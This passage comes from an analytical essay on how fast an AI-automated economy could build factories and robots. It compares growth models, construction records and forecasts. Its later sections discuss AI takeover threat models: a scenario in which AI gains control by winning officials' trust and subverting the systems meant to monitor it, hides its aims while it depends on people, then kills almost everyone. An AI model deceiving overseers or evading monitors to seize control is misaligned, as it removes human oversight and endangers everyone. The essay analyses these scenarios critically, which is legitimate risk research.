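| 50% of output | 6 months | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% of output | 1 year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% of output | None | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% of output | 1 year | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

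A one-year lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling, but only about seven months to a doubling in steady growth. Each extra month of build time delays the first doubling by about seven weeks, compared with seven to ten days for a doubling in steady growth.

Construction lags slow growth more at the start for two reasons. The model begins with no fast-growth projects under way, so nothing new opens until the first lag has passed. The planner also has to expand in rounds, first adding plants that make machines and metals, then using their output to build power stations. Each round adds another lag, as with chains of dependent plants in chipmaking.

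Record speeds would therefore matter most in the first few years. Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that energy would double in a little over three years with six-month builds, and in about six years with the average American build time of 27.7 months. This assumes that equipment takes as long as buildings to complete, which exaggerates the gap, but a difference of two or three years seems plausible.

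The second doubling is much faster in every row, because by then the economy has far more of the plants that make other plants. At a 50 percent investment rate and a six-month lag, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, compared with 4.3 for the first.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

In a 2025 Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure without modelling separate industries. They make two rough estimates of how quickly robots could double in number, and both come to about a year.

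Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate starts from American manufacturers, who own physical capital worth about twice the value they produce each year. This implies a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI could reduce to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but call this a small factor because "very ambitious factories can be built in less than a year". They don't give an example or explain why ordinary factories would match ambitious ones. The lag equation still supports treating build time as a small factor, since cutting it from two years to one shortens the doubling time by only three months.

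The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year, and so repay its cost in five months. But Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the number of robots could double that fast, because their owners would have to build new factories in weeks instead of one to two years. They describe this as a 50-fold speed-up. They settle on a doubling time of one to two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the people who now design and manage production.

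The 50-fold figure is probably too pessimistic. A yearly return of $240,000 on $100,000 is a growth rate of 2.4 per year, which would double the number of robots every 3.5 months if construction were instant. By the lag equation, the number of robots would double every five months if factories took a little over five months to build, which is two to five times faster than they are built now. Factories would not have to be built in weeks, because work on each new set could start before the last was finished.

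The cost of those factories is a more serious obstacle. If it reduced the return below about 1.66 a year, the robots could not double in five months, however fast construction was. Davidson and Hadshar's appendix ends more cautiously than it begins, with an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years". That is closer to Binder's result for the transition than to the one for steady growth.

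### What an average lag leaves out

Using half the build time as the lag between spending and completion is a good approximation when builders spend evenly. For a four-year build, an exact calculation gives a doubling time of 23 months instead of 22. The lag is shorter than half the build time if the expensive parts arrive last, as the chips do in a data centre.

The lag is longer if a finished plant takes time to reach full output. A typical chip factory takes about 30 months to build and another 18 to reach full production. If output rises evenly over those 18 months, the total lag is two years, with 15 months from construction and nine from the ramp-up. An economy in which every plant behaved like this would double every 22 months. Building five times faster would reduce the doubling time only to 17 months, because the nine-month lag from the ramp-up would remain.

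Average build times also leave out the time that finished plants spend waiting for one another. In the earlier example of twenty plants that can't work until all are ready, the average plant takes 27 months to build but the slowest takes about 61. The resources in the average plant then wait nearly four years, and an economy made up entirely of such groups would double every 31 months instead of every 18. Most plants can find other customers and suppliers, so this is an extreme case, but unpredictable build times could still slow growth more than the average build time suggests.

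In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each sector its own lag and adds commissioning time for industries such as chipmaking. These lags assume that AI removes all regulatory delay and that every sector routinely builds at the "fastest currently-demonstrable benchmarks", with limits for processes such as concrete hardening. None of the evidence from fast builds so far supports assuming record speed everywhere, but the assumption has little effect on modelled growth. With these lags, the economy grows at 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 under the simpler lags of the first part, which shortens the doubling time by about a month.

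Binder leaves out the time orders spend in a queue. For example, a large transformer counts as three months of manufacturing, although American buyers have recently waited more than two years for one. Leaving out the queue is reasonable for steady growth, where transformer makers expand as fast as their customers, but in the first few years the queue would cause delays.

### Bottlenecks inside broad sectors

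Dividing the economy into more sectors could raise or lower the growth estimate. Without lags, the estimate is 0.71 a year with 71 sectors and 0.79 with 398, because broad sectors mix industries that need little capital with others that need a lot. But even 398 sectors can hide a shortage of one essential machine, as in chipmaking, and more detail could lower the estimate by exposing a product whose output is hard to expand.

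In the discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter doubted that heavy spending could overcome the long lead times in chipmaking, and suggested that chips might hold back the fourth doubling even if they didn't hold back the first. An economy can rely on existing capacity for a while, or divert it from other uses, but by the fourth doubling it would need 16 times its original output and would have little capacity left to divert.

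### A perfect planner and a finished workforce

The planner in the transition model knows every industry's needs years ahead and never commits the same steel to two uses. America's wartime planners fell well short of this. A market would avoid some of their mistakes by raising prices, but investors would make others, such as building too many factories, as happened in China's solar industry. Binder's transition times are therefore best cases, given the methods the model assumes.

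An economy without a planner could still grow quickly. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If that share were 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output would double in about five years. With 0.1 percent, doubling would still take only about twelve years, because the sector's own growth soon matters more than the initial investment.

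Full automation from the first day is a larger assumption. Commenting as djbinder, Binder says the model takes for granted the research needed to create AI and robotic workers. He adds that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times more computing than expected. Economists also doubt that automation will be complete. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" in production restrain explosive growth, because the tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from the rest.

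Binder replies that a few unautomated tasks would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This could work for a task like wiring a building, provided that people have time to learn it. But it wouldn't speed up a task like approving the building, because twenty times as many officials wouldn't hear a legal challenge twenty times faster. Tasks like this slow growth by lengthening the build time rather than by using up labour.

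These assumptions limit what the calculation can establish. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) thinks that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right for the model's overall forecast, but the finding that steady growth is not very sensitive to build time is more reliable, because it follows from the arithmetic of compounding and holds for a wide range of growth rates.

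### Plants designed for fast growth

An automated economy would have little reason to copy today's factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder points out that an economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years. The machine would hardly matter for nearly all of its working life, so a cheaper one that wore out sooner would be a better investment.

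Binder also removes offices, locker rooms, drivers' cabs and other things that factories have only because people work there. This alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Older production methods would also help if labour were almost free. A steel mill of 1947, for example, employed more people but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. With such changes combined, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

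This estimate is less certain than the earlier ones. Binder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how far engineers could slim down each type of plant and equipment, and says its answers are not based on empirical figures. About half of the gain from cheaper, shorter-lived plant comes from simpler buildings. These have at least one modern precedent, as Meta built one data centre faster than any of its others by installing the chips in tents.

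Build times matter more in an economy like this, and once plants are cheap enough, they are the main limit on growth. Suppose better designs raised the growth rate without construction lags to 2 a year. The one-good economy would then double in 4.2 months with instant construction, 5.9 months with six-month builds and 9.8 months with two-year builds. If further improvements doubled the lag-free rate to 4, the economy with two-year builds would still take 6.9 months to double.

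In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers a much more extreme redesign, in which a solar power system is made to last one year instead of 25, with thin panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. In about ten days, it would produce as much energy as it took to build, whereas today's solar panels take about a year. When the factories that make the parts are counted, the system could double every 13 days, or every 16 with delays for processing materials and building the factories. Some of the technology, such as the type of solar cell, is not yet used on a large scale.

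Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could slow the growth of such an economy more than energy, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. The design avoids nuclear reactors, partly because they take so long to build. Making everything smaller might also speed up growth. An engineer commenting on the third part calculated that a robotic machine shop a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, since most industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale.

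An economy that doubled every 16 days would double more than seven times in the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus, so existing construction records would be of little use for predicting its growth. But the fact that these records are slow by comparison doesn't prove that a simpler plant could be built in days. Nobody has built one of these factories, so Binder estimates their build times from the materials they would contain.

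## What the records show about AI takeover

An argument about AI takeover has to start with AI systems that run in data centres and rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, whereas a growth model can start when machines already do all the work. Build-speed optimists think these systems could stop relying on people within a few years, while takeover skeptics think it would take decades.

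### The optimists' argument

Optimists expect fast construction to become normal because builders have already finished some large plants in months. They attribute the slower projects to a lack of labour, coordination or permission. In future, they think, AI and robots will supply the labour and coordination, and governments in a hurry will waive the permits.

The first step of the argument is true, if "months" means about ten for a car factory and four for a data centre in an existing building. The second is only partly true. Permits and disputes did delay some of Germany's gas terminals, but turbines, transformers and lithography optics are scarce because few factories make them, and more workers on site would not have shortened the wait for them.

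The third step is a forecast, and most factories are still a long way from it. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. It also describes General Motors' attempt in the 1980s to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, without people. The robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the plant. Those robots had almost no intelligence, though, so their failure is weak evidence about what far more capable AI could do with better robots.

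### Converting factories instead of building them

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks AI could begin with existing factories. He and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive red tape. Displaced workers build the factories, following AI instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

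In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Kokotajlo says a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories and convert them, since cars and robots need similar parts and materials. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarises the result as "a robot economy in months". Kokotajlo's main precedent is the Second World War, when American car makers switched to building bombers.

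Willow Run, the best-known wartime example, was a fast new build rather than a conversion. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, writes that the government asked Ford to build the bomber factory, and that three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. The project drew on Ford's managers and its experience of staffing factories, so it is good evidence that a car company can switch products, but not that an existing car factory can be converted.

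Tesla is converting the Model S and Model X production area at its factory in Fremont, California, to build Optimus, its humanoid robot. It stopped making the cars there in early May 2026. Crews cleared the old assembly line in 46 days, including its concrete pits, according to *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網. *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, gives about four months for removing the old equipment and installing the new, including a production line bought from Germany. But that report appeared only two months after car production ended, so the figure must either be a plan or include earlier work.

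Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla's weekly output then rose from a few dozen robots in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Managers hoped to have a line capable of making more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000. But the hands are fragile, and suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and data collection, and doesn't intend to sell this version.

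Tesla's quarterly update in October called Optimus production an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Musk now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026), which would be 17 to 20 months after the last cars. A large American factory takes 27.7 months on average just to complete, so conversion probably still saves most of a year.

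The speed of converting a plant is thus partial evidence of how fast one can be built. Tesla didn't have to prepare a site, lay foundations or put up the main building, and it kept many of its workers. As in a new factory, it still had to buy new equipment, find suppliers for about 10,000 different parts and learn to make the product. The owner of a car plant can also convert it only once, and loses the plant's car production.

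Fremont may be an unfairly hard test, because Tesla is still designing the robot while learning to build it. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and the robot's AI as the remaining obstacles. Superintelligent AI would presumably solve the AI problem and help a great deal with the hands and durability. A plant making a finished design might reach full output much sooner.

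The number of factories is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. Twelve lines the size of Fremont's, at their full planned capacity, would make a million robots a month. Fortune (2026) reports that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, so parts for 12 million a year would cost about $420 billion. The scenario's investors, who put in trillions, could afford that. But Fortune also cites Bank of America's forecast that only 90,000 humanoids will ship worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Suppliers of motors, gears and hands would have to expand enormously to serve even a dozen full lines, though not all of the scenario's robots would be humanoid.

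### Five times faster than wartime

*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AI could convert an economy about five times faster than wartime governments did. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group based this guess partly on Musk's speed. He argued that if Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, human ability is probably not close to any physical limit, and superintelligent AI should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

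The argument is reasonable but limited, because its estimate of human ability is based on Musk, who is famous for speed. Part of any record-holder's lead is luck or circumstance, and Tesla's factories in Texas and Germany took nearly twice as long to build as the one in Shanghai. Kokotajlo's evidence for Musk's advantage is SpaceX's lead over its rivals, which depends on much besides building factories.

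Rodriguez objects that lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology would delay the robot economy. Kokotajlo answers that the wartime figures already include such delays, and that superintelligent AI would overcome them faster than people did. The figures do include such delays, but the second point assumes that all delays would shrink in proportion. Suppose a three-year conversion includes six months of waiting for machines that can't be made any faster. To finish in a fifth of the time, or 7.2 months, the other 30 months of work would have to be done in 1.2 months, which is 25 times faster.

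Alexander's version requires a smaller speedup. He suggests that superintelligent AI could do in one year what took three in the 1940s, though he says he is sceptical of this part of the scenario. If the same six months of waiting remained, the rest of the work would have to go five times faster.

Kokotajlo also asks critics to name a specific bottleneck, and says the scarce minerals people have suggested to him are nowhere near enough to change the overall story. The optics for EUV lithography are a better candidate, though a shortage would hold back advanced chips more than robots.

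*AI 2027* supports its longer-run growth rate with a different calculation. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, each weighing about two tons. If the factory weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs roughly 600,000 tons and makes its own weight in cars in under five months. But this comparison leaves out the mines, mills and toolmakers that supply the factory's steel, glass and machines, which would also have to double. Binder's model includes them and gives a steady doubling time of about a year, but with a slower start.

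### The skeptics' thirty years

Nikita Sokolsky thinks the projects on Collison's list had too much earlier work behind them, so *Contra EY* looks at inventions that had little to build on. It counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, 36 from the first synthesis of mRNA vaccines to their mass production, and 63 from the first working submarine to one that sank a warship. Sokolsky infers that AI would need at least 30 years to stop relying on human supply chains.

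These examples have the opposite selection bias to Collison's, because Sokolsky chose inventions that took a long time. One commenter points out that nobody was pressing hard for submarines during much of those 63 years. Here too, the times depend on the start and end points chosen. Sokolsky counts 40 years for the atomic bomb, starting from Einstein's theory of relativity, but the Army's project took about three. The countries fighting the First World War had built tens of thousands of aircraft by 1918, well before the 27 years ended.

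Thirty years may still be realistic for a technology nobody has invented, such as the microscopic factories Yudkowsky imagines, but it is much harder to justify for supply chains that already exist. Sokolsky's example is a pencil, which needs saws, railways, graphite mines and millions of workers. AI would have to replace the workers but could keep the saws and railways.

In a stronger part of *Contra EY*, Sokolsky quotes a commenter on why AI couldn't simply hack a factory and make it produce something else. Even highly automated plants make a fixed set of products, and people have to feed in materials, move parts between lines and adjust the machines for a new design. Tesla's experience at Fremont supports this, since it owned the factory and still had to tear out the line. But the argument supports a delay of months or a few years, not thirty years.

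In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder also argues that manufacturers can't expand production of one advanced product without expanding production of all its components. She is responding to the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagined robot factories copying themselves across the Nevada desert. Hossenfelder asks who would mine and transport the materials for those factories. If robots did, someone would have to build those robots first. She thinks a robot revolution will take decades at best.

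Her premise is correct, but suppliers can expand at the same time as their customers, as all four stages of China's solar industry did after 2020. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, where every supplier also has to grow, energy output still doubles in about four years. Dependence on components can therefore explain a delay of several years, or longer where there is only one supplier.

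Hossenfelder's other reason is that anything people have to do is slow. She notes that CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. AI could write such a plan far faster, but governments might take as long as ever to approve it.

### Scaling, repair and know-how

Timothy B. Lee relies more on robots that companies have already tried to sell than on historical inventions. In his conversation with Cotra, he describes Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. It worked well when he saw it on a university campus, and it needed no breakthrough to spread. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still far from common. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits limited their use.

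Repairs matter because the number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts. Building a million robots a month would maintain a fleet of 120 million if each lasted ten years, but only about 230,000 if each lasted a week. Making robots more durable could therefore increase the fleet far more than building their factories at record speed.

Ajeya Cotra asks Lee whether he would extrapolate production growth once robots were as good as human bodies. He agrees that manufacturing growth becomes predictable at that point, but says durability does not. If Bank of America's forecast growth continued beyond 2030, manufacturers would have made 100 million humanoids after about 11 years and a billion after about 14. Both periods fall within the 10 to 20 years Lee allows for scaling up.

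Cotra thinks AI limits today's robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. The broken robot hands at Fremont suggest that bodies are still a serious problem. Lee concedes that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

Their other disagreement is about unwritten know-how. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs beforehand because automating them is profitable, and that sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. The first reply seems stronger for chip factories, which have much to gain from automation,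 than for obscure suppliers with little reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work at those suppliers.

### Where the forecasts start

The forecasts look further apart than they are because they start from different events.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | A million robots a month | About 1 year |
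| Cotra | AI has the necessary abilities | Widespread use within the AI industry | Probably no more than about 2 years longer |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Better than even odds within 10 years |
| Lee | A robot with all the needed human abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 years |
| Lee | The present | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years; under 10% within 20 |
| *Contra EY* | Human-level AI, expected around 2040 | Independence from human supply chains | At least 30 years |
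| Nautilus | 2024 | Robot revolution | Decades |

Lee's and Cotra's central dates are about 40 years apart. Lee allows 10 to 20 years for scaling, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 years before a suitable robot exists. Cotra allows about eight years for AI to gain the necessary abilities and two for putting them to use. Scaling therefore accounts for 8 to 18 years of the gap, and the other 22 to 32 come from disagreement about when AI and robots will be good enough. These figures are rough, since medians don't subtract exactly and the two forecasts describe slightly different milestones. Still, most of the gap would remain even if Lee and Cotra agreed about construction.

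Sokolsky starts counting later still, from the arrival of human-level AI. If that came ten years earlier than he expected, by his argument independence would come in about 2060 instead of 2070, with no change in how fast people build.

### Taking control without new factories

AI may not need its own industry to take control. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before any of the special economic zones exist. The AI gains control by advising officials, winning their trust and subverting the systems meant to monitor it. It kills almost everyone only in mid-2030, after two years of building factories with human permission. In this scenario, slower construction would delay the killing but would not return control to people.

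The skeptics reply that people could still stop AI that depended on them. Sokolsky argues in the comments that people would notice its attacks and might destroy the chips it runs on, so it would have to behave well for decades. Lee hopes that people would refuse to spend their lives taking orders through an earpiece, though he accepts that AI could run a society this way at least ten years before robots could replace human workers.

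AI's dependence on human workers gives them some power, but dictators also depend on millions of workers and can rule them for decades. Workers have to refuse together, and AI that controlled communications or had loyal human followers could make that very hard. In Sokolsky's timeline, people voluntarily hand their supply chains to AI because it raises their living standards, and he expects AI to destroy them in the end. Slow construction gives them 30 years to change their minds, but that time is of little use unless they notice the danger.

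Needing human workers gives AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, though how strong depends on how many it needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and wants researchers to track the number. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing people. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the work is spread across the world and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, for example, when a machine there fails.

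An AI that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't have this reason to hold back. Sokolsky considers whether such an AI might provoke a nuclear war or release a virus, and answers that either people could already do these things or AI would need long research to develop the means. That people could already do them isn't very comforting. As a commenter replies, a government seriously trying to destroy humanity in these ways would be alarming, even though the means already exist.

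### Methods that don't use ordinary factories

The other way to avoid slow construction would be a technology that grows more like a living thing. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI starts by ordering custom proteins from a laboratory and ends up with microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. Kokotajlo points out that grass can double in weeks and algae in hours, so physics permits an economy that grows this fast. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability.

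Sokolsky answers that AI would need decades of laboratory work because it can't simulate biology well enough to skip experiments. He cites the limits of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which couldn't handle proteins bound to certain other molecules. AlphaFold 3 could do much of this by 2024, about two years after he wrote. Predicting a shape is still much easier than designing a working machine, and he is probably right that AI would need many experiments. But they might not take decades, since AI could run thousands at once if people gave it the laboratories. Lee also thinks a new kind of technology might take decades, but he doesn't claim it is impossible.

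Neither construction records nor the comparison with grass can settle this dispute. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that living things prove fast doubling is possible, but calls them weak evidence about what AI could build. It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. It identifies only one public example, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system.

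### The build speed each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | What it needs from construction |
|---|---|
| AI takes control while people still do the physical work | Nothing new |
| AI kills everyone with existing weapons and doesn't survive | Nothing new |
| AI becomes self-sufficient within ten years | Tens of millions of capable robots, but no record builds |
| The world makes a million robots a month a year after superintelligence | About a dozen very large lines at full output within that year |
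| AI can't become self-sufficient for 30 years after matching people | Far slower construction than today's, or decades of research first |

Self-sufficient AI could start with the power stations, mines and chip factories that people had left behind, which reduces the amount of construction Cotra's forecast requires. If AI needed 30 million robots to run and repair them, manufacturers starting from 90,000 in 2026 would reach that total in eight to nine years if output doubled annually, or in about 13 years if it grew as fast as China's solar industry did after 2020. They could double output every year with ordinary factories if they started building enough of them in advance. The robots would also have to last and be able to do the work.

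The scenario in *AI 2027* is much more demanding. Tesla expects to need 17 to 20 months to bring one converted line to large-scale production, while the scenario requires the equivalent of twelve such lines at full capacity within about a year. All twelve would have to be brought up at close to record speed at the same time, and parts suppliers would have to keep up.

Construction would fill the skeptics' thirty years only if it were very slow, for example if fifteen factories took two years each and each had to wait for the one before. But builders could start most of the fifteen at the same time. Even with a four-year expansion at a sole supplier and two more years to reach full production, construction would take only a fraction of the thirty years. Most of the delay would have to come from research that AI couldn't speed up, or from people refusing to let it build.
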